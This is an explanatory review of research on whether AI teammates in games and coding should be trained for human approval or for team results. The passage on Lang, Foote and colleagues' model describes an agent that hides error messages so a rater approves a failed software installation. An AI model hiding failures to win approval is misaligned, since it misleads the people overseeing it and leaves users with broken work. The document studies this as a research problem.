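# Whether AI teammates should be optimized for human approval or for joint outcomes

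## What an AI teammate is and how one is trained

An AI teammate is an AI system that takes its own actions in a task it shares with a person, where both affect the result. Examples include a program that plays one hand in a cooperative card game and a coding agent that edits a project while a developer directs it and fixes its mistakes.

People who build AI teammates regularly have to choose which version to release. Teams of a person and version A might score higher, for example, while people who have tried both versions would rather work with version B. Designers also have to choose a training objective for the next version, the quantity that training pushes the system to increase. This could be the team's score or how much people like the system.

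People often prefer the AI teammate that achieves the best joint outcome. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), 66 people played with three AI partners. Teams with the strongest partner averaged 476 points, against 370 and 356 with the others, and 48 people ranked that partner first. The averages don't show whether the other 18 scored worse with the partner they ranked first. But in a larger experiment, with 241 people playing a card game with AI partners, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) found that the team's final score only weakly predicted which partners people liked.

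### Two actors and one score

Most of the experiments use shared-reward tasks, in which two or more actors work in the same environment and all receive the same reward. No actor can do better by making a partner do worse, so when a team of capable actors does badly, the cause is probably poor coordination. Usually each actor also lacks information that another has, such as what certain cards are or what the other is about to do.

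*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two tiny games to show why cooperating with humans differs from competing against them. In both games, the AI assumes the human will play perfectly, and the human makes a mistake. In the competitive game, the AI chooses a branch where it expects 3 points and gets 7 because of the mistake. In the cooperative game, it chooses a branch that would give the team 8 points if the human replied well, but the team gets 1, the worst result available. An AI that assumes perfect play from the other side loses little by it in chess, but the same assumption can be disastrous in teamwork.

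**Hanabi** is a cooperative card game for two to five players, which Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, proposed as a test for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, ranked 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one stack per colour in rising order. Players see everyone's cards except their own. On each turn a player does one of three things:

- gives a hint, which names one colour or one rank and points out every matching card in a partner's hand. This costs one of the team's eight information tokens;
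- discards a card, which recovers a token;
- plays a card. If it is the next one its stack needs, it stays. If not, the team loses the card and one of its three lives.

The game ends when the team completes all the stacks, when it loses its third life, or when each player has taken one more turn after the team draws the last card. Every card in a stack earns a point, so the maximum is 25.

A Hanabi team never has enough hints to describe every card fully, so good players use each hint to convey more than its literal content. If a partner identifies a single card as red, the holder can reason that the hint would have little point unless the card were playable now, and play it without knowing its rank. Much of the skill in Hanabi consists of such conventions, and two players who use different conventions will misread each other's hints.

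Human pairs on one online platform average 17 points in Hanabi, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021). Averages from different papers are not always comparable because researchers score lost games differently. Bard and colleagues follow the published rules and give zero to a team that runs out of lives, while many others let the team keep the points it had. Researchers still use the game, and *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) includes a study in which 94 people each played two rounds with another person, two with a rule-based program and two with a learned one.

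**Overcooked** is a video game about cooking under time pressure, and Carroll and colleagues built the simplified version that researchers now use. Two cooks share a small grid-shaped kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, fetch a dish, fill it and carry it to the serving counter. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) uses tomatoes instead of onions. Each delivery gives both players 20 points, and the aim is to deliver as many soups as possible before time runs out. A cook can move in four directions, wait, or interact with whatever is in front of them.

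Both cooks can see the whole kitchen but not each other's plans, and the layouts require them to coordinate. One is so cramped that the cooks block each other, and another separates them so that neither can serve a dish alone. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) used the game with 40 human players. Teams of a person and an AI generally scored below teams of two AIs, a gap the paper attributes to differences in how much Overcooked the participants had played.

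### Training on the score

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing an action in each situation) to increase its total reward. For a cooperative game, the obvious reward is the team's score. Designers sometimes supplement it early in training. Carroll and colleagues, for example, also rewarded their agents for steps such as putting an onion in a pot, then reduced those extra rewards to zero as training went on.

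The agent also needs a partner to practise with for a very large number of games. Bard and colleagues trained some of their Hanabi agents for 20 billion steps, which is more than any group of people could play. The usual substitute is self-play, in which the agent practises with copies of itself. Self-play has produced programs that beat the best humans at chess and Go. In cooperative games, however, the copies learn together, so they can settle on any private code that happens to work.

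*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) explains the effect with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking and earn a point if they choose the same one. They can only guess, so they match one time in ten. If one lever is instead worth 0.9 points, guessing among the other nine earns about 0.11 on average, while choosing the 0.9 lever earns 0.9 every time, provided both strangers see that it is the only one they can both single out. Self-play does not find this answer. Two copies that train together settle on one of the full-value levers and earn the whole point each round. When either copy then meets an agent from a separate training run, which has most likely settled on a different lever, they fail to match.

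Hanabi involves many arbitrary choices of this kind. Hu and colleagues found that agents trained with one self-play method averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from other runs of the same method. In one mismatched pair, the first agent used a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", but the second responded to that hint by playing its second card.

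Their remedy, other-play, changes what the agent maximises. Write J(π₁, π₂) for the expected score when policies π₁ and π₂ play together. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂). Other-play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In Hanabi, φ shuffles the colours, so a code in which blue means one thing and red another no longer raises the score. The best agents trained this way, which also learned to predict which of their cards were playable, averaged 24.06 with their own training partner and 22.07 with agents from other training runs.

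The researchers then had 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, each play one game with an other-play bot and one with a self-play bot.

| Partner | Average score with people | Games in which the team lost all three lives |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play bot | 9.15 | 85% |
| Other-play bot | 15.75 | 45% |

Two different people played each deal, one with each bot. The other-play bot did better on 15 of the 20 deals and worse on three. The test is small, and Hu and colleagues call the numbers preliminary, but the gap is large.

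In Overcooked, the private codes are habits of movement. Carroll and colleagues describe self-play agents in a ring-shaped kitchen that had learned to expect traffic in only one direction. People don't follow that rule, so the agents kept walking into them until the person gave way. The researchers then recorded pairs of people playing, trained a model to imitate them, and trained an agent to score well alongside that model. In a study with 60 people, each of whom played with one type of agent, the agent trained with the human model beat the self-play types in three of the five kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because real people adapted to the inflexible agents, which their simulated human could not do.

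These failures don't count against the joint outcome as an aim. Self-play raises the score of a team made of two copies of the AI, but the joint outcome that matters for an AI teammate is the measured result of a person and the AI together. Other-play and the imitation model are both attempts to close that gap while still training on the score.

### Training on human judgements

The other source of reward is what people think of the agent's behaviour. A person could in principle rate everything an agent does, but Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, considered this impractical for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They instead trained a second neural network, called a reward model, to predict which behaviour people will approve, and used its predictions as the agent's reward.

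The procedure runs as three processes side by side. The agent acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to collect more predicted reward. Meanwhile a person watches pairs of video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better, or that they are equally good, or that no comparison is possible. The reward model then updates to fit all the comparisons so far. To connect rewards with choices, the researchers add up the predicted reward over each clip, giving totals R₁ and R₂, and assume that

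P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

If the two clips have equal total predicted rewards, the probability that a person prefers clip 1 is 50%. It rises to about 73% if clip 1 leads by one point and about 88% if it leads by two. Training adjusts the predicted rewards so that these probabilities match people's choices as closely as possible. The researchers also allowed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

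Training an agent from human feedback can take little human time. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of it was enough to teach a behaviour such as a backflip. On the standard benchmark tasks, the researchers had a true score, which they hid from the agent and used only to check the result, so human judgement stood in for something measurable. They had no such score for the backflip, so human judgement was the only test of success.

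### From games to assistants

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), describes three kinds of training that developers now apply to a language model after it has learned to predict text. Instruction tuning teaches it to answer in the expected format. Preference tuning, usually through a reward model, adjusts its style to what people like. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards rewards it for results that a program can check, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. A current model may therefore have been trained on both approval and outcomes.

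The checked outcome, however, is usually one the model reached by itself. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model Composer mainly in simulated programming environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues note in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) that the computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. *RealCLI* (2026), a benchmark of command-line coding agents, suggests how much this can leave out. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 58.5% for carrying out the tasks autonomously, but 8.5% once the benchmark also counted how it communicated, coordinated and kept to safety rules with a user. The lower score combines conduct with results, so it does not purely measure what the person and agent achieve together.

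Cursor trains its Composer model on customers' reactions. It deploys a version, turns users' responses into rewards, and can release an update about every five hours. In a live comparison, users kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Kept edits are an ambiguous sign, since a developer may keep code because it works or because it looks right. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* announced a later version in May 2026, trained partly on rebuilding deleted software features, with the existing tests used to check the results. Cursor also worked on this version's communication style and advertises it as "more pleasant to collaborate with".

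*CollabBench* (2026) trained two versions of a language-model partner, one with an added reward for the emotional side of the collaboration and one without, and had 15 people work with both. Each version finished its task in significantly fewer steps than the untrained model, and the added reward made little difference to speed. Participants trusted the version without it less and called it efficient but cold. With so few participants, this is a hint at most. The comparison resembles the designer's choice between optimizing for approval and for joint outcomes, except that here the better-liked partner was about as efficient as the other.

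Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, expect the choice to be harder in practice. In their example, a developer may like a coding assistant that just hands over code, but come to rely on it too much and end up with worse software. An assistant that admits uncertainty or stops to ask a question is less welcome at that moment but may leave the pair better off. They argue this but do not test it. The example also shows that the question now extends beyond games to writing, programming and decisions, where there is no final score.

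The question is whether designers should train AI teammates to win the approval of the people who work with them or to improve the joint outcome, even when those people would have preferred a different partner.

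## What "approval" and "joint outcome" can mean

"Approval" and "joint outcome" can each refer to several quantities, and an AI teammate can do well on one and badly on another covered by the same term. A designer who has decided to train for either one therefore still has to choose which quantity to use.

### When people approve, and what they approve of

Suppose a coding agent proposes replacing the software library that handles payments in a developer's project. The developer can approve the plan before the agent carries it out, rate the work once the new code runs, and then decide whether to give the same agent the next job. A month later the new library fails during a sale, and she judges the change again. This last judgement is hindsight approval, because she now knows the consequences, and it may well contradict the other three.

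Approval given before a step rests on a forecast of what the step will lead to. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use such forecasts as a training reward in *MONA*. A rating given right after the work can reflect whatever has visibly happened so far. Approval given in hindsight reflects more of what happened and can also serve as a training signal, but the designer has to wait for it.

Choosing a partner differs from rating one because the person then has to work with the partner they chose. *Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025) collected both kinds of judgement from 116 people who played Overcooked with three versions of an AI cook. Players could set the habits of one version, for example by encouraging it to deliver dishes. They could see but not change the settings of another, and the settings of the third were hidden. After each round they rated how enjoyable,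 predictable and effective the partner was. After nine rounds in a kitchen, they chose a version for the tenth.

Asking people to choose between two AI partners doesn't show whether they would rather have neither. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) addressed this in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, using a coin-collecting game. In one study, 301 people each played a round with an AI and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. The researchers treat this choice as a proxy for the decision to adopt an AI system at all. They expect it to be less affected than a questionnaire by people giving the answer they think the experimenter wants.

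Approval can also be about different things. A person may like a partner because the team did well, or because of how the work went (a process preference). Two questionnaires in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* deal only with the process, so a player could give high marks on both after losing badly. One covers a single stretch of work, including whether the partner made its goals clear. The other covers the sense of being a team, including what the person contributed and how much the partner helped.

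Asking people which partner they preferred mixes approval and joint outcome. Comparing partners at equal scores can separate them. McDonald and Gonzalez adjusted for score statistically and found that people still enjoyed the cook they could control more than either of the others. In three of the five kitchens, people also tended to encourage one of that cook's habits and discourage the other, although different settings scored as well or better.

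### Which outcome

The team's score is the usual measure of the joint outcome, but it doesn't show what the partnership adds. Suppose a person working alone scores 50, the AI alone scores 85, and the two together score 80. The person has gained 30 points, but the team does worse than the AI alone. Li and Nakahara (2026), in *Measuring the Collaboration, Not the Agent*, count a team as complementary only if it scores higher than each member does alone.

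Li and Nakahara tested this measure with a simulated analyst who worked with an AI to find the sensor readings associated with failures in a semiconductor factory. The team beat both the analyst alone and the AI alone in 34.7% of the settings, and in all of those the analyst knew little about which sensors mattered. Analysts who knew at least half of the relevant sensors did better alone. No people took part, and Li and Nakahara claim only that their measures respond as they should. Still, the same AI could plausibly help a novice and hold back an expert, so anyone reporting the person's gain has to specify whose gain it is.

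It also has to specify a baseline, which need not be working alone. In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained an AI partner for the online team game Honor of Kings by rewarding it for how much it improved players' personal results over what they achieved with an earlier AI.

Team scores can also hide how hard the person worked. In *Collaborative Gym* (2024), 99 people worked with a language-model agent over 150 sessions, and every session ended with a finished piece of work. The paper attributes this to the people taking the initiative to make sure the task got done. A designer who looked only at the completion rate would credit the agent for the people's effort.

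One remedy is to subtract the effort:

net outcome = score − k × effort,

where k is the number of points that a unit of effort costs. Li and Nakahara measure effort by counting how often the analyst has to reject or change the AI's proposals. *Human Tool* (2026) instead asked people about their mental effort, in a system where the AI runs the project and calls on the person for particular judgements. On a creative task, average quality, as scored by a language model, was 68.38 with this system and 58.56 without it, and people reported less mental effort. The system therefore comes out ahead whatever k is. If quality and effort had both gone up, the verdict would have depended on k, and no experiment can settle how much a person's effort is worth to them.

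The joint outcome also depends on how long researchers measure it. A partner that raises this month's score may leave the person less able to do the work next year. To detect this, researchers would have to test people working alone, before they start using the partner and again some time later.

Li and Nakahara track how the AI's memory affects performance over time. When the AI kept the simulated analyst's earlier judgements, the corrections needed to reach a set quality fell from 2.18 in the first session to 0.70 in the fifth. When it did not, corrections rose from 1.95 to 2.47. Fewer corrections save effort in later sessions but give a real analyst less practice, so this measure could improve while the analyst's skill declined.

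### The aims as formulas

Write π for the AI's policy and h for the way the person acts. The expected team reward is

J(π, h) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Rₜ ],

where Rₜ is the team's reward at step t, Σₜ adds up the rewards over all the steps, and E is the average over the many ways a game could go. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a soup delivered 100 steps later is worth about 37% as much. McDonald and Gonzalez train their agents on an objective of this form. Retained skill counts for nothing in it unless the designer builds a reward for it into R and lets the sum run long enough to include it.

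The matching formula for approval has to allow for the fact that people judge what they see, which may not be everything that happened:

A(π, h) = E[ v(o) ],

where o is what the rater sees and v(o) is the approval they give it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, offer a precise model of v:

v(o) = Σₛ B(s | o) × G(s).

Here s is a complete sequence of events, G(s) is its true value, and B(s | o) is the probability the rater assigns to s after seeing o. The rater's approval is therefore their best guess at the true value.

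Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a working installation is worth 10 to the user and a failed one is worth 0. The user sees a log without errors and thinks there is a 90% chance the installation worked, so v(o) is 9. If the agent has hidden the error from a failed installation, the true value is 0, and the approval is 9 points too high.

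If G is simply the team's score, a rater who saw everything would approve of partners exactly in proportion to their scores, and any disagreement between A and J would come from missing information. A process preference adds another term, so that

v(o) = expected score + p(o),

where p(o) is the value the rater puts on the way the work went. The two sources of disagreement call for different responses. Showing people more of what happened, or asking them later, can correct a mistaken guess about the score. It won't change the mind of someone who knows the score and dislikes being overruled.

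Designers who care about both quantities can combine them in a weighted sum,

(1 − λ) × J + λ × A,

where λ runs from 0 (only the score counts) to 1 (only approval counts). Alternatively, they can set a floor c and choose the policy with the highest J among those for which A is at least c.

### A choice among three partners

Suppose a designer has three partners to choose from and has measured the team's score and people's approval for each, both on a scale from 0 to 100. The last three columns give the weighted sum for three values of λ.

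| Partner | Score | Approval | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | **85** | 65 | 50 |
| B | 84 | 70 | 82.6 | **77** | 72.8 |
| C | 70 | 80 | 71 | 75 | **78** |

The totals are 90 − 50λ for A, 84 − 14λ for B and 70 + 10λ for C. A and B tie at λ = 1/6, and B and C tie at λ = 7/12. So A has the highest total when λ is below 1/6, B when λ is between 1/6 and 7/12, and C when λ is above 7/12. An approval floor of 60 rules out A, which leaves B as the choice because it scores higher than C.

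If the designer instead records the same approval on a scale from 0 to 10, A gets 4, B gets 7 and C gets 8. People's opinions of the partners haven't changed, but A now wins for every λ up to 2/3, B wins from there to 14/15, and C wins only above 14/15. At λ = 0.5 the choice moves from B to A. Readers therefore can't interpret "We gave approval and performance equal weight" without knowing the units.

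In Overcooked, Carroll and colleagues award 20 points for each soup, while McDonald and Gonzalez award 1. If both teams added the same approval rating to their reward with the same weight λ, approval would count twenty times as much relative to a soup in McDonald and Gonzalez's version.

Gao and colleagues add players' personal goals to the ordinary task reward with a weight of 2. Dividing the weighted sum (1 − λ)J + λA by (1 − λ) gives J + λ/(1 − λ) × A, so a weight of 2 corresponds to λ = 2/3. Personal goals didn't necessarily matter twice as much as winning, because their relative importance also depends on how many points the researchers assigned to each.

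A single score can have the same problem. Li and Nakahara's quality score combines several parts, and under their original weights, the simulated analyst scored higher alone than with the AI. When they raised the combined weight on readability and scale from 0.40 to 0.60, the analyst scored higher with the AI.

It is clearer to state how much score is lost for each point of approval gained. Moving from A to B lowers the score by 6 points and raises approval by 30, a loss of 0.2 points of score per point of approval. Moving from B to C lowers the score by 14 points and raises approval by 10, a loss of 1.4 per point. A designer can then ask whether a point of approval is worth 1.4 points of score in the job at hand, which is still a hard question but is about the partners rather than the scale.

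An approval floor is less sensitive to units. A floor of 60 becomes a floor of 6 on the shorter scale and still picks B. The floor depends only on the order of the approval ratings, so it suits questionnaires, where nobody knows whether the step from "poor" to "normal" is as large as the step from "good" to "perfect".

A floor can also lead to a partner that no weighted sum would select. Add a partner D with a score of 76 and an approval of 75. A floor of 72 selects D, but for every λ either B or C has a higher total, because D falls slightly below the straight line between them. The drawback of a floor is that it excludes a partner just below it, however high that partner's score. A partner with a perfect score and an approval of 59 would lose to B.

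Designers can also set a minimum for the score instead. Gao and colleagues describe an agent that helps with the player's personal goals only while its estimate of how the match is going stays above a threshold. Below the threshold, it goes back to trying to win.

### Hard cases

Suppose an AI with live traffic data rejects every route a driver proposes, and its own route is always faster. Before the trip, the driver disapproves because she thinks her route is better. On arrival, she may still disapprove, because she knows how long the trip took but not how long her own route would have taken. If she later sees both times, she may approve of the result and still dislike working with the AI.

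Approval matters even to a designer who cares only about arrival times, insofar as it changes what the driver does. J(π, h) depends on the person as well as the AI, and people stop listening to partners that annoy them. Suppose the right route takes 30 minutes and the driver's own choice takes 40. If she follows a perfect navigator half the time, her trips average 35 minutes. If she always follows a more agreeable navigator that picks the 40-minute route one time in ten, they average 31.

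A navigator that only advises is also a borderline case of a teammate. In one study in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, 133 electric-car drivers rated how cooperative Tesla's trip planner was. The researchers left out their questionnaire on the sense of being a team because the planner only recommends routes and charging stops and has too little agency.

Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, tested something close to a partner that does everything alone. In their study of 287 people, a person and an AI each steered a marker around a screen to catch moving targets. One of the five AI agents planned its own best route and ignored which target the person was chasing. When targets were scarce, teams with this agent had the highest average score, but the people in them had the lowest individual scores. Participants chose this agent in only 20%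 of the comparisons that included it.

In the extreme case, the person never catches anything. The team's score may be excellent, and its score net of effort even better, because the person has done no work. But for the same reason, the team does no better than the AI alone, and the person gets no practice.

The measures of joint outcome therefore disagree here even before we consider approval, and the right one depends on why the person is taking part. Someone who wants last night's files backed up should be glad to do nothing, but a student pilot should not. When the person does nothing, there is arguably no joint outcome, only the AI's output. Training on the team's score can't rule this out, because J adds up the points regardless of who earned them.

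Before testing their AI partner, Gao and colleagues asked 30 experienced Honor of Kings players what they wanted from a match. A high personal performance score got more votes than victory. The same 30 people then played alongside both the new agent, which was trained to help with goals like this, and the older agent, which was trained to win.

| Players | Win rate with the older agent | Win rate with the new agent |
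|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 52% | 46.7% |
| Top 30% | 34% | 30% |

Each group had only 15 players with 20 matches each, so drops of this size could be chance, but the new agent also won slightly less often in 10,000 simulated games. Players still rated it higher for the gaming experience and overall.

If winning is the joint outcome, the new agent is probably the worse partner. But if these people play for fun, winning was only a proxy for the outcome, and what they say is the best evidence about the real one. For a player like this, approval is the outcome, and a designer who prioritized the win rate over it would help nobody on the team, unless another person on the team wants to win.

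Even for a single player, approval can depend on when it is measured. Gao and colleagues' agent sometimes lets the player take a prize it could have taken itself. Players rated the agent right after each match. A player who later learned how often it had done this might look back on those matches less fondly.

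## What people's preferences between AI partners track

In studies where people play with several AI partners, they tend to like a partner more when the team scores higher, but the link can be weak. Their preferences also depend on how much they get to contribute, whether they can control the partner, whether its moves look sensible, and whether it seems to understand them and mean well. Training an AI teammate for approval could therefore produce a different partner from training it for the joint outcome.

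### Preferring a partner that scores no better

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared SmartBot, a Hanabi partner that follows hand-written rules, with an other-play agent that Hu and colleagues had trained to cooperate with strangers. The researchers expected people to score higher with the learned agent and to like it more.

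Each of the 29 participants played a practice game and then three games with each partner, without knowing which was which. They rated the partner after every game and compared the two directly at the end. Scores did not differ significantly between the partners (p = 0.709). Yet in the direct comparison, participants significantly favoured SmartBot on all seven questions about the partner's quality, including which one they preferred, trusted and understood more, which understood them better, and which was more reliable and the better player. They were split only on which partner took more mental effort, and their comments suggest that some found the learned agent easy to play with because they had given up on working with it.

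With 29 people, the absence of a significant gap doesn't show that the two partners scored equally. Three participants reached 24 out of 25 with the learned agent, yet all three gave the strongest possible answer in favour of SmartBot. The participant with the highest combined total favoured SmartBot almost as strongly.

| Participant | Total over three games with the learned agent | Total over three games with SmartBot | Preference for SmartBot (4 is neutral, 7 is strongest) |
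|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 57 | 28 | 7 |
| 19 | 68 | 48 | 7 |
| 20 | 70 | 35 | 7 |
| 2 | 68 | 54 | 6 |

Siu and colleagues singled these people out for their high scores, so they are not typical. They do show that someone can score twice as high with one AI partner and still prefer the other.

Participants may not have realised which partner helped them more. Their ratings of how well the team was doing correlated only weakly with the score (r was about 0.28), and their ratings of the partner's own play did not correlate significantly with it. Hanabi scores also depend on the deal, so three games are weak evidence of how good a partner is. Part of the preference could therefore come from a wrong guess about the score and part from caring about how the game was played, and we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed.

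The finding of similar scores also depends on how researchers score lost games. Siu and colleagues let a team keep its points after losing all three lives. In *The Convention Gap* (2026), human-AI teams averaged 12.1 points under this lenient rule and 7.2 when lost games counted as zero, because 57.4% of their games ended on a third mistake. Teams of two AIs dropped only from 11.7 to 10.7. Two AI partners with the same average score under the lenient rule could score very differently under the strict one if people lose more games with one of them.

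In 2025, Siu and colleagues ran the larger Hanabi experiment, with 241 people. Each person played four games with each of two partners from a pool of eight, and the researchers analysed the last three games of each set. Participants earned a dollar for every point they averaged. After each set they responded to statements such as "I trust the bot to do the right thing", and the researchers added up six of the answers for a teamwork rating out of 35.

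The correlation between the team's score and the teamwork rating was 0.35 across all eight partners. One of them was a bot that plays random legal moves, and it had both very low scores and very low ratings. Without it, the correlation fell to 0.20, so score accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings. On the fitted line, a score ten points higher in a 25-point game goes with a teamwork rating only about two points higher. Score matters when one partner is hopeless, but it is a weak guide to which partner people will like when all of them can play.

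### A fair share of the work

Mayer and colleagues designed their target-catching experiment to find out what else people respond to. Each participant tried two of the five AI agents in three-minute rounds, once with at most five targets on the screen and once with at most 15. Targets were worth up to 15 points each. After each pair of rounds, participants chose the agent they preferred. Each agent changed colour between the two settings so people would judge it afresh.

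All five agents plan up to three catches ahead, and they differ in how they treat the person.

| Agent | What it does | Chosen when targets were scarce | Chosen when targets were plentiful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Plans its own best route, whatever the person is chasing | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Leaves out targets the person is already going to catch | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | As Omit, but stays in the half of the arena away from the person | 49% | 68% |
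| Delay | As Omit, but waits about as long as the person does between catches | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | As Omit, but goes for the lowest-value targets | 67% | 44% |

When targets were scarce, Omit's teams scored almost as much as the Ignorant agent's. When targets were plentiful, Omit's teams scored slightly higher, though the difference was not significant. So a designer could make the agent far more popular with little or no loss in points by having it give up the targets the person was after, since the person then caught more while the AI caught less.

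The researchers modeled people's choices with the same kind of formula that Christiano and colleagues use for choices between video clips, but replaced the predicted reward with a weighted sum of an agent's features and estimated the weights from the choices. Neither the person's score nor the AI's had a clear effect, but the gap between them did in both settings. People preferred agents whose scores were closer to their own, and they minded falling behind the AI more than getting ahead of it. When targets were scarce, "steals", in which the AI catches a target that the person had marked first, also mattered a lot.

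Mayer and colleagues conclude that people want to contribute meaningfully. This seems right, but results with the Delay agent show that evening up the scores is not enough. Delay differs from Omit only in its pauses, which the researchers added to narrow the gap between the person and the AI. Participants caught the most with Delay when targets were scarce, but they chose Omit over it 77% of the time in that condition and 65% when targets were plentiful. There were only about 29 people for each pair of agents, so these percentages are rough. They suggest that people want a partner to leave them the part of the job they have started on, rather than hold itself back so that they can look good.

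### Being able to set the partner's habits

Control could appeal to people simply because it makes a partner easier to foresee. McDonald and Gonzalez designed their main Overcooked experiment in a way that separates the two. They had trained a cook whose habits a person can adjust, by adding three rewards to the ordinary one:

r′ = r + ω₁ × (it delivers a dish) + ω₂ × (it puts an onion in a pot) + ω₃ × (it plates a soup).

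Each bracket equals 1 when the cook takes that action itself and 0 otherwise. The weights ω change randomly between training games, and the cook can see them, so it learns a different way of playing for each combination. After training, a person can set a weight to 1 to encourage an action, −1 to discourage it, or 0 to do neither. Participants had one control for onions and one for both plating and delivery.

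Participants used a 21-point scale to rate all three versions of the cook, whose settings were adjustable, visible but fixed, or hidden. The figures below come from a statistical model that controls for the kitchen, the settings and the score.

| Change | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing the settings, compared with not seeing them | +1.76 | +0.39 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
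| Choosing the settings, compared with not seeing them | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |
| One more dish delivered in the round | +0.90 | +1.25 | +1.23 |

Seeing the cook's settings made it seem almost as predictable as choosing them did, but did not make people enjoy it significantly more. Choosing the settings did raise enjoyment, by roughly as much as one extra dish (see table), so control appeals to people beyond making the cook predictable. Participants also picked the cook they could control for the final round more often than either of the others.

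Control raises expectations as well. People rated the cook higher on every measure when they thought it had followed its settings, and for effectiveness and enjoyment the difference was larger when they had chosen the settings themselves. A partner that ignores an instruction therefore loses more goodwill than one that departs just as far from settings the person didn't choose.

If participants had cared only about dishes, the settings they chose for the final round should have followed the average scores. In three kitchens, they leaned towards encouraging one habit and discouraging the other. In a fourth, they split between two settings that were both worse than the best one. Most people made the obvious choice of encouraging everything only in the kitchen where the AI has to do all the cooking and serving.

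McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this as a preference for predictability, since a cook that sticks to one job is easier to work around. People might also want a predictable partner because its mistakes are easier to catch, but nobody in this experiment had to supervise the cook. Participants earned a bonus for each dish, so many of them may have wanted the best settings but not known which they were. They had only three rounds with the controllable cook in each kitchen to try nine combinations of settings before they chose. The preference for having control is well supported, but the claim that people knowingly gave up dishes for it is not.

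### Moves that look like mistakes

A partner can also lose approval through a few bad moves. In the 2025 Hanabi experiment, Siu and colleagues counted dominated moves, which are worse than another available move whatever the other player does. An example is discarding a card that the hints had already shown to be playable.

The researchers gave participants a button to press whenever a partner's move seemed questionable, without defining "questionable". Dominated moves were very rare when the AI agents played with each other. Most agents discarded a known playable card in well under 1% of their turns. But 13% of the presses after a discard were for that mistake, and 43% of the presses after a played card came when the partner should have known the card was unplayable.

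The fitted line suggests that the rating falls by 9 points out of 35 for each extra percentage point of known playable cards discarded. However, no agent except the random bot made this mistake in more than about 0.5% of its turns, and the difference between SmartBot (0.4%) and the most careful agent (close to zero) corresponds to a drop of about 3.6 points. The researchers measured these mistakes in games between AIs, so each agent has a single value, and the line is fitted to only seven agents, excluding the random bot. The slope would also reflect anything else that people disliked about SmartBot. Across participants, the frequency of this mistake predicted ratings about as weakly as the score did (r = −0.20). The button presses are better evidence because they record what people objected to at the time.

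People judge an AI partner by how its moves look to them. Siu and colleagues mention a move by the Go program AlphaGo against the champion Lee Sedol, which observers first took for an error and later saw as decisive. A teammate that made such a move could lose its partner's trust before the benefit appeared. The researchers suggest training AI teammates not to make such moves, or explaining the moves in advance, which assumes that approval is worth some lost points.

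Appearances also mattered in the target game. Mayer and colleagues found in pilot tests that people saw the AI as erratic if it changed its plan for small gains, so all five of their agents switch only to a plan that is at least 20% better. Their Bottom-Feeder was among the most popular agents when targets were scarce and each low-value catch helped. When valuable targets were plentiful, people rated it less competent than any other agent, including the Ignorant one, and it won only 44% of its comparisons. Participants liked having the best targets to themselves, except when their partner was plainly wasting its time.

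Some of the best-rated partners in the 2025 experiment were learned agents, whereas in 2021 people had seemed simply to prefer hand-written rules to learned behaviour. These agents were trained with off-belief learning, which starts from play based only on what the cards and hints reveal, without private conventions. Each further round trains the agent on the assumption that its partner plays at the previous level. The version with four rounds averaged 24.2 points with a copy of itself, more than SmartBot (23.3) or the other-play agent (23.9).

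The off-belief agents also scored higher with people than the other-play agent did, although the other-play agent did better when paired with agents from unrelated methods, which seems the most relevant test. In those pairings it averaged 16.4 points, and the four-round off-belief agent averaged 13.5. Excluding the random bot, agents' scores with unfamiliar AI partners had no significant relationship with how people rated them (r = 0.05).

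People clearly preferred SmartBot to the other-play agent in 2021 but rated the two similarly in 2025. The participants' experience may explain the difference. In the 2021 study, the 19 self-described experienced players rated the other-play agent much lower than the ten less experienced people did. The two groups gave SmartBot about the same ratings, and the less experienced group rated the two agents similarly. In 2025, only 93 of the 241 participants rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or more out of 7.

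### Feeling understood and well treated

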